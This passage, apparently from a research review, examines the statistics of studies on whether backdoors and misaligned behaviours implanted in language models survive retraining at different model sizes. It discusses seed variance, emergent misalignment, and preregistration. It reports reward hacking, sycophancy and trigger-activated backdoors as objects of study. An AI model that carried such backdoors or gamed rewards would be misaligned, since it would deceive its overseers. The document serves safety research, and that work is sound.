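They then drew a separate size curve for each seed. In the counting task, the curve for seed 93 jumped suddenly and the curve for seed 205 was nearly straight, even though both came from the same recipe. The same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different shapes, so each curve was a series of independent draws, one from each size's distribution. A curve looked smooth if every draw came from the same cluster and abrupt if the draws switched from the lower cluster to the upper one.

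The share of networks that succeeded mostly grew gradually with size, even where single-seed curves jumped. The addition task did have one real threshold, at three layers, below which almost no network succeeded. Most seeds succeeded only at a much larger size, so a single-seed curve would usually have put the threshold too high.

Survival of a backdoor could behave the same way. Suppose each run either removes the backdoor or leaves it whole, and the probability of survival rises smoothly over five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A study with one run per size cannot show this smooth rise, because each size yields only "removed" or "survived". It would show a single jump from "removed" to "survived" 57% of the time, survival at one size but removal at a larger one 41% of the time, and the same outcome at every size the remaining 2% of the time.

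About four runs at each size would give 80% power to detect this trend from the survival counts, because a change from 10% to 90% is very large. Locating a threshold or working out the shape of the curve would take many more runs.

Clusters can also move an average in a surprising direction. When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting networks, the average score first fell and then rose. The average among successful networks rose throughout, so the dip came entirely from a change in how often networks succeeded. A straight line fitted to such a curve could have a slope near zero even though size has a large effect. For persistence, it would help to publish both the share of runs in which the behaviour survived and the average persistence rate among those runs, for each model size.

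The experiments with Qwen2.5 test the result on models closer to those used in persistence studies, but they compare only two sizes, so they cannot show a curve. Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the model further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, some of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they had not relearned the answer format, while the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored about 25% or higher, but they showed the same kind of split when the mixture contained fewer MMLU questions.

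Size shifted the tipping point, much as it did for Lelle's poisoned adapters. If the same happens in retraining, a comparison using a fixed recipe may test one size at its tipping point and another well past it. Changing the amount of retraining could then make the size effect appear or disappear, which is one possible explanation for the Qwen2.5 backdoor results at two learning rates.

Larger models can also vary more between seeds. In a test of English grammar with 80 seeds per size, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%.

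### The pull of the largest model

In the slope formula for five sizes, the middle size has no influence and the largest has a weight of 0.4. If the only run at the largest size comes out 40 points too high, the slope will be 16 points per decade too steep, which is more than the 15-point trend the study was designed to find.

Training five seeds at each of the four smaller sizes and one at the largest is still a defensible way to save compute. If the compute per run is proportional to model size, this saves more than half of the total. The standard error of the slope grows by only 27% if researchers give every run equal weight when fitting the line. It grows by 61% if they fit the line to the five averages as though all were equally reliable, as readers also tend to do by eye with a graph.

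The best-known size trend in emergent misalignment depends on a few very large models. It concerns how models acquire a behaviour, not whether they keep it, but the statistical problem is the same. Schreiber and Goldstein scored misalignment on a ten-point scale and measured how much higher each model scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Across 13 models, that difference had a correlation of 0.67 with model size (*p* = 0.012).

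Two of the 13 models are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion parameters, and they account for 76% of the total squared deviation in size. Without the four models of 200 billion parameters or more, the published results for each seed give a correlation of only 0.32, or 0.34 with size on a logarithmic scale. With nine models, a correlation this weak could easily arise by chance (*p* is about 0.4). The rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme sizes, is 0.40 and also not significant.

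(The same per-seed results give 0.79 for all 13 models, not 0.67, so the published figure must rest on slightly different data or calculations. The size of one of the four, GPT-4o, is an outside estimate.)

A weaker correlation below 200 billion parameters does not show that the trend is false there, because leaving out the largest models narrows the range of sizes, which lowers a correlation even when the underlying slope is unchanged. On a linear scale, the slope hardly changes when those models are left out, moving from 0.42 to 0.53 points per 100 billion parameters. On a logarithmic scale, it falls from 1.3 to 0.45 points for each tenfold increase in size, with a standard error of about 0.47. The results for the smaller models are compatible with a steady trend, no trend, or the threshold above 200 billion that Schreiber and Goldstein suggest.

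Noise between seeds contributes to this uncertainty. Eleven of the open models had results for two seeds, and the differences between the two seeds' results imply a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.5 points. After averaging two seeds, the remaining noise is enough to account for roughly a third of the variance among the nine smaller models. The three open models that reached significance with only one of their seeds are all among the five with the largest effects.

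Two other studies of emergent misalignment seem to contradict the rising trend. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Dickson in which larger models, within a range of 1 to 32 billion parameters, were less misaligned (correlation −0.63, *p* = 0.07). Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship between size and misalignment among the eight models in their EMERGE benchmark, and the correlation calculated from their results is −0.06. The intervals below use the standard formula for correlations. The number of models in Dickson's study was worked out from the published correlation and *p*-value.

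| Study | Models | Largest size | Correlation with size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein, all models | 13 | 671B | 0.67 | 0.19 to 0.89 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, below 200B | 9 | 120B | 0.32 | −0.44 to 0.81 |
| Dickson | 9 | 32B | −0.63 | −0.91 to 0.06 |
| Domingues and colleagues | 8 | 70B | −0.06 | −0.73 to 0.67 |

The three results for smaller models overlap so widely that they barely conflict. Dickson's study had a power of only 49%. Detecting a true correlation of 0.67 with 80% power takes about 15 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. Few laboratories could find 85 suitable models, let alone fine-tune them, so any study of this kind would probably miss a modest relationship between size and misalignment.

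### Training settings that change with size

Larger models usually need lower learning rates, so studies that compare model sizes often vary the training settings too. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the 70-billion-parameter models trained at half the learning rate of the smaller ones and made 20 passes through the data, compared with three for the smaller models in the reward hacking and emergent misalignment experiments. The researchers suggest that reward hacking increased because larger models carry it out more coherently, but the increase could also be due to the nearly sevenfold difference in passes.

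For sycophancy, the settings differed in the opposite direction. The training set had about 20 examples, and the smaller models updated their weights after each one, for about 200 updates over ten passes. The 70-billion-parameter models combined 16 examples in each update, so they made at most 40 updates over 20 passes.

A control on a small model could separate the two explanations. The researchers could retrain the 8-billion-parameter Llama organisms with the settings they used at 70 billion and see whether reward hacking rises there too. Their usual three passes took about 20 minutes at that size, so 20 passes should take a little over two hours. If reward hacking still fell, model size would be a much more plausible cause of the reversal.

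The learning rate could also affect the emergent-misalignment trend. Schreiber and Goldstein set it separately for each model, using standard rules of thumb. They found that cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of its misalignment and left its performance on the training task almost unchanged. If the rules of thumb led to relatively strong training for large models, part of the correlation with size would come from the strength of training.

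Even identical settings do not guarantee a fair comparison, because models of different sizes learn at different speeds. In the runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found significant misalignment, the last checkpoint without it came at step 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1, step 12 or 24 (depending on the seed) for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and step 28 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. All the models trained for about 40 steps. If Schreiber and Goldstein had stopped training at step 10, they would have found misalignment only in DeepSeek-V3.1. They might have found it in many of the smaller models after 200 steps.

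In removal experiments too, an effect as large as that of the learning rate in the Llama rebuild could easily hide a difference between model sizes or create an apparent one. Researchers can protect against this by trying several learning rates at every size and publishing results from the whole course of retraining. This need not multiply the number of runs, since six runs per size could be split into two seeds at each of three learning rates. The average slope would then describe a range of reasonable recipes instead of one.

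Checking whether the learning rate changes the size effect takes more data than detecting the effect. The Qwen2.5 comparison showed a weak slope at one learning rate and none at the other, but the difference between two slopes has a standard error √2 times that of either one. With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a difference of 15 points per decade would take about 12 runs per size at each learning rate.

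### Different families on one axis

When a graph combines models from several developers, the models differ in data, architecture and post-training as well as size, and these other differences can have a larger effect than size does. Schreiber and Goldstein measured an effect of 3.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.8 for its base version, which has the same number of parameters. At 70 billion parameters, the effect was 1.5 points for the base version of Llama-3.1 and about zero for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3.

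A model's size can be measured by its total parameters or by the parameters it uses for each token. These counts differ for mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and several of the others, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the parameters. Counting only the active ones would move these models far to the left on the graph.

Comparing models within a family avoids some of these problems. In Schreiber and Goldstein's results, the effect rises from 0.07 at 8 billion parameters to 1.5 at 70 billion in the base versions of Llama-3.1. It also rises from −0.97 to 0.23 between the two GPT-OSS models, and from 0 to 0.27 to 1.1 across three sizes of Qwen3. If the order within each family were random, all three would rise with size one time in 24 (½ × ½ × 1/6). This is better support for a size effect than the correlation among the nine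 smaller models, although one pair of instruction-tuned Llama models shows a slight fall. Domingues and colleagues had two such comparisons, with one seed each, and neither shows a clear rise. Gemma-3 scored 0.217 at 4 billion parameters and 0.220 at 12 billion, and Qwen3 fell from 0.236 at 8 billion to 0.197 at 32 billion.

A model's architecture can also change the effect of a fine-tuning recipe. The least susceptible model in EMERGE was the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, with an average shift of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues point out that it has ordinary attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Their adapters left the corresponding part of the other 48 layers untouched, so fine-tuning may have been less able to change this model than the others. Its low score may therefore reflect where the adapters were attached more than its size or safety.

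Comparing sizes within one model family, as Canale's preregistered study does with Qwen2.5, removes many of these differences. But each size in a released family comes from its own pretraining run, with peculiarities like those Chang and colleagues found, and using more seeds for implanting and retraining does not average them out.

If σ_M is the standard deviation of these peculiarities around the trend line, the standard error of the slope for five sizes over two decades becomes

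√((σ_M² + σ²/*r*)/2.5).

With a σ_M of 10 points, the standard error cannot fall below 6.3 points per decade, however many runs the researchers do at each size. The power to detect a true slope of 15 points per decade would then be at most 66%. Adding sizes or repeating the comparison in a second family reduces the error that comes from σ_M. Pretraining several models at each size also reduces it, but Hu and colleagues have so far done this only up to 4 billion parameters.

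## What preregistration adds, and the first preregistered measurements across sizes

A persistence study involves dozens of decisions, and researchers can leave many of them until the results are in. They may then choose the analysis that shows the clearest effect, without intending to mislead. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publish their hypotheses, number of runs and planned analysis before seeing any results, usually on a site that records the date. They can still depart from the plan, but readers can see where they did.

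Medicine adopted preregistration for clinical trials, and psychology followed after many of its findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a project in which 97% of the original psychology studies had significant results but only 36% of the repeat studies did. Preregistered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results. Flexible analysis in earlier studies could explain this if it exaggerated their findings, but researchers who preregister may also differ in other ways.

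### Six choices that can wait for the results

| Choice | What a plan can fix |
|---|---|
| Survival threshold | One value, above the rate at which an ordinary model shows the behaviour |
| Checkpoint | The step at which the test takes place |
| Learning rate of the retraining | The values to try, and how to combine their results |
| Exclusion of failed implants | The lowest acceptable persistence rate before retraining |
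| Test prompts | The full list |
| When to stop adding seeds | The number of runs, or a schedule of analyses with stricter thresholds |

Suppose that two retraining methods are equally good, and researchers try each on five organisms. With five runs per method, Fisher's exact test is significant only if the survival counts differ by at least four. If the researchers set the survival threshold beforehand, this happens by chance at most 2.1% of the time. If they look at the ten persistence rates first and pick the threshold that best separates the methods, it happens 7.9% of the time, because 20 of the 252 equally likely ways to rank the runs allow a suitable threshold. (When outcomes are bimodal the choice matters less, since any threshold between the two clusters gives the same verdicts.)

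Trying more recipes creates more chances of a false positive. If the researchers repeat the experiment with new organisms at a second learning rate, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.921², or 15%. With two different backdoors at each learning rate, it is 28%.

Excluding a single run can also make a weak result significant. If a behaviour survives in four of five runs under method A and in one of five under method B, the *p*-value is 0.21. If the researchers then decide that implanting had failed in the one run that lost the behaviour under A, and exclude it, the *p*-value falls to 0.048. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test of whether language models leave out medical information, departed from its registered analysis. That analysis excluded empty answers and averaged the scores for each scenario, and one of six models missed significance under it (*p* = 0.08).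 The researchers instead analysed answers individually and gave that model's empty answers an omission score of 4, when the hypothesis only required a median above 0.5. They published both analyses, so readers can see the effect of the change.

Standard analyses can also hide multiple tests. A study that varies both the retraining method and the model size typically tests for an effect of method, an effect of size and an interaction. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) puts the chance of at least one false positive among three such tests at about 14%, and cites a survey of 819 psychology papers, only about 1% of which took this into account.

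*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes that this inflation is widespread. It accepts that the error rate rises when researchers test a joint claim, which any of several tests could establish, without adjusting for the number of tests. But a claim about one particular threshold has only the error rate of its own test. This defence works if the study's conclusion is equally narrow. Readers of a persistence study usually want to know whether a retraining method works, and if success at any threshold or checkpoint would have led to the same main conclusion, the claim is a joint one.

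Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much such choices can matter. It tested whether an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a language model's estimates towards that number, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt wording and analysis. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI models are especially open to this kind of search because each further attempt takes so few resources. In persistence research, this argument applies mainly to rescoring finished models with other thresholds, prompts or judges.

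### Eight questions or forty-eight

In the best-known experiment on emergent misalignment, the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the choice of test questions. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on insecure code. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the model's answers were misaligned about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior", but only 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions.

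The discovery still holds at the lower figure, because models trained on secure code did not show the misalignment. But a team that used the 20% figure to plan its own experiment would collect too few answers if the true starting rate was 6%. It would need nearly four times as many to detect that retraining had halved the rate in one model.

### Burden, exponent and verdict

Canale has published the first preregistered measurements of how the effort of correcting a model changes with its size. The alignment burden is the effort that a given training method needs to bring an unwanted behaviour down to a fixed target. Canale models it as

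*B*(*N*) = *aN*^α,

where *N* is the number of parameters. If a model becomes 100 times larger, the burden grows 10-fold when the exponent α is 0.5, 100-fold when it is 1 and 1,000-fold when it is 1.5. The dividing line is 1 because Canale assumes that the budget for safety training grows in proportion to *N*. Below it, correction takes up a shrinking share of the budget, which Canale calls "scaling helps". Above it, the share keeps growing, which Canale calls "alignment debt".

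Burden can be measured as the number of failures a fixed search finds, the training needed to reach the target, or the ability the model loses. Canale measured the training needed, both in examples and in computation. The computation per example is proportional to *N*, so the exponent for computation is the exponent for examples plus one. If a behaviour takes 200 examples to remove at every size, its exponent for computation is exactly 1.

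The decision rule uses a margin of 0.1 on either side of the dividing line at 1. A behaviour counts as "scaling helps" only if its whole confidence interval is below 0.9, and as "alignment debt" only if the whole interval is above 1.1. If the interval lies between those values, correction "keeps pace". Any other result is undetermined. The intervals are wide enough to hold jointly for all five analyses with 95% confidence, which limits the chance of any false verdict among them to 5%.

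The full protocol requires at least five sizes of one model family, spanning a hundredfold range, all trained on the same data and corrected with the same recipe. It also requires two measures of burden to agree. Canale has so far run only reduced versions, with a single measure.

The full protocol requires precise measurements of the burden, *B*. Let σ be the scatter of ln *B* around the fitted line. With five sizes spaced evenly on a log scale over a hundredfold range, the 95% interval for α is ±0.87σ. An interval of ±0.1 therefore requires σ to be no more than about 0.11, which means measuring the burden at each size to within roughly 11%. In Canale's first study, σ was 0.59. With that much scatter, one run at each of five sizes would give an interval of about ±0.5, too wide to distinguish an exponent of 0.6 from one of 1.

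### What the two studies found

The first study reanalysed other researchers' published data on classifiers built from Pythia, a family of small open models. Canale registered the analysis before examining any outcome. Across eight model sizes, with two seeds per size, the computation needed to make the classifiers resist an attack grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). Either seed alone gave a similar exponent (0.65 or 0.55) but left the verdict undetermined. The training recipe also changed with size, which probably lowered the exponent.

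For the second study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with the same recipe at every size. The experiments on the first three behaviours in the table used seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with three seeds at each size except the largest, which had one. The backdoor experiment had one seed at each of five sizes up to 14 billion, a range of only 1.5 orders of magnitude.

| Behaviour | Target rate | Exponent | Interval used for the verdict | Verdict |
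|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 55% (50% is the neutral level) | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | 10% | Not estimable | None | Undetermined |

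When the retraining data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. Blind retraining removed it only from the 3-billion-parameter model. At the other four sizes, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples of blind retraining, at least 16 times as many as targeted retraining needed. Finding this gap at four sizes is good evidence that knowing the trigger helps.

The backdoor results provide almost no information about the effect of size. In four of the five blind runs, the burden exceeded 4,096 examples by an unknown amount, so lines with very different slopes fit the results equally well. The only removal was at the middle size, where a second seed might have given the opposite result. If survival does not depend on size, four survivals in five runs are compatible with a true survival rate from 28% to 99%.

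The sycophancy result shows how much one run at the largest size can matter. The only registered run at 72 billion parameters hovered around the target and needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples to meet it. Canale then added two seeds at that size, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, as the models of 14 and 32 billion had. The overall exponent moved only from 0.89 to 0.83, since most of the data came from smaller models, and the verdict remained undetermined. The exponent for models of 7 billion parameters and above changed more. With the single seed it was 1.22, and sycophancy seemed to be turning into alignment debt among the larger models, but with all three seeds it fell to 0.93.

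Canale added these seeds because the first result looked odd. Repeating only surprising runs can bias a study, because a run that fits the expected pattern by chance is never repeated. The paper therefore keeps the preregistered result as its main one and reports the three-seed result beside it. The 72-billion-parameter runs for false answers and risky preferences still have one seed each.

A registered target can also turn out to be a poor basis for comparing models. Before any correction, the rate of false answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, so the largest model started almost at the 10% target. In an exploratory check, Canale instead measured how much training it took to halve each model's starting rate. When both targets were scored in the same way, the exponent was 0.09 for the 10% target and 0.57 for the halving target, and the verdict changed to undetermined.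 The original verdict is still the answer to the registered question, but it is weak evidence that larger models learn the correction more efficiently.

Canale also registered a replication on five sizes of Qwen3, keeping the code, data and decision rule unchanged. The decision rule again gave "scaling helps" for false answers and risky preferences, with exponents of −0.53 and 0.30 respectively. The verdict for risky preferences depended on the smallest model, which lost too much general ability during correction to count as a success at any point. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

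The published list of deviations includes a budget increase from $200 to $300 partway through the experiments, after some results were in. Canale states that the money went to steps already in the plan and that no result led to dropping or repeating a run. The larger budget still did not cover the backdoor's two other planned seeds, the backdoor experiment at 32 billion parameters or a second model family. Without the registration, readers would not know that the backdoor experiment was meant to have more than one seed.

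### Deciding beforehand what counts as a replication

In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) studied models used to detect signs of employees misusing their access, and asked how far an analysis setting has to move before the evidence for an explanation disappears. For one detector, a small change was often enough. To see whether this depended on the training run, Angdembay first declared what would count as a replication, then tested detectors trained with three other seeds.

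One condition required each detector to have at least ten days of test data with a measurable effect under each of two settings. The detector with seed 44 had 13 and 11 such days and met all the other conditions, so it replicated the result. The detector with seed 43 had 4 and 3, and the one with seed 45 had 8 and 9. Angdembay classed both as uninformative because they had too little data to confirm or contradict the result.

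The declared summary is therefore that one seed in three replicated. Without a rule, an author could have left out the uninformative seeds and reported one success in one attempt. Lowering the minimum from ten days to eight would apparently have added seed 45 as a second success, since it met the other conditions. Persistence studies have a similar problem when a new seed produces an organism that barely learned the behaviour. The plan has to state whether to count that organism as a failure, exclude it or train another.

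### Leaving room for exploration

Researchers often object that a fixed plan would stifle discovery. In the Llama rebuild, for instance, researchers noticed the backdoor's strange returns because they looked at many checkpoints without a firm hypothesis. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) notes that even psychologists disagree on whether preregistration suits the development of computational methods. It suggests running preliminary experiments, or registering the procedure for choosing settings instead of the settings themselves. A plan for a persistence experiment could commit to trying three learning rates on two spare organisms and using the best one for all the others.

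Writing a workable plan requires some exploration. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) studied how removing a model's refusals affects its other decisions, and registered a prediction about decisions made with a confidence of 0.45 or less, but at most 0.2% of decisions fell in that range. The researchers then tried a cutoff of 0.60, and for one model the effect was the opposite of the one predicted. They reported the registered prediction as unconfirmed and the new cutoff as exploratory. A small pilot would probably have shown that too few decisions fell within the first cutoff to test the prediction.

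The usual compromise is to explore on some runs and confirm on others. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which learned rules survive pretraining, named three replication seeds before training them, then left the finished models untested until it was time to check the registered predictions. Similarly, a persistence team could explore freely on five organisms and keep five more for a single test. Vaccaro's template also asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering, since the registered plan may already be the best of many they tried.

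### Failures that nobody planned for

Training can go wrong in ways that researchers did not plan for. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026), a study of models for Indonesian regional languages, reports that one model had learned nothing from its smallest training sets, a problem discovered after the results were computed. Those runs had only four weight updates, which the software had most likely skipped, and the predictions were 99 to 100% identical to those of an untrained model. In a persistence study, the same fault during retraining would make the implanted behaviour appear to survive completely.

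Plans can cover the more common failures with general rules. Canale's protocol called for repeating any run that stopped for technical reasons with the same seed. The rule applied when a 72-billion-parameter model failed to load because the previous model was still in memory. Such a rule is safe if the failure is unrelated to the result, but riskier when training becomes unstable, because the runs that crash may be the ones in which retraining was about to damage the model or remove the behaviour.

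For less predictable problems, researchers can register an amendment before they continue. One of Angdembay's planned tests stopped at a numerical check, so the declared verdict was "does not replicate". The cause was rounding error, so Angdembay registered an amendment and repeated the test with more precise arithmetic. The result then replicated, and the paper reports this alongside the original verdict.

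The plan for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) was stricter. Any recorded deviation reduced every claim to "descriptive only", and one deviation did so for the whole fourth study. This rule stops researchers from excusing deviations, but it could also tempt them not to record small ones. Listing each deviation with its date and its effect on the result seems more practical for long training projects, where some deviation is almost certain.

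### Plans with too few runs

Registration does not make a small experiment more powerful. A registered comparison with three runs per condition still cannot reach significance with Fisher's exact test. Canale's backdoor exponent is undetermined even though the rule for judging it was public.

A plan can contain a test that no result could pass. Angdembay required a ratio to be at least 5 but later realised that it could not exceed 2.9 for a detector with 64 internal coordinates. Running the planned analysis on simulated results exposes such mistakes before any training. Canale did this for the Pythia study and found that the usual method gave 95% intervals that contained the true exponent only 90 to 92% of the time, so the registered analysis used a wider interval.

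Registration also does not oblige researchers to publish their results. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), whose researchers committed each plan to a public code repository before the pilot, describes this "file-drawer" problem and points to registered reports as the remedy. In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before the experiment, and the journal or conference agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Reviewers of a persistence study could ask for more model organisms while there is still time to train them.

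### Registered reports in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried this format on a small scale. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) drew up questions for preregistering language-processing studies and argued for registered reports. Workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 reviewed and accepted papers before the experiments were run. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that registered reports are harder to organise than simple preregistration because they need qualified reviewers at the planning stage. Simple preregistration needs only a third party to record the date.

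A registration date proves when the researchers published the plan, but not that they had no results by then. Someone studying a small open model could train 20 organisms in an afternoon and register the most successful analysis the next day. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers who use language models to analyse data should register their analysis for a model that is not yet released. Persistence researchers could likewise commit to repeating their experiment on the next release of an open model family. They could not have run that experiment in advance, though the new model might differ in ways that change the result.

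*On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (Massacci, 2026) proposes a system for software engineering that would also suit experiments with expensive replicates. Reviewers would first assess a registered proposal, and the following year anyone could carry it out and submit a short report of the results. If five laboratories each built and retrained two organisms from one registered recipe, they would have ten replicates, more than most laboratories have trained from any single recipe. The measured spread would then include variation from differences in the laboratories' hardware and software.
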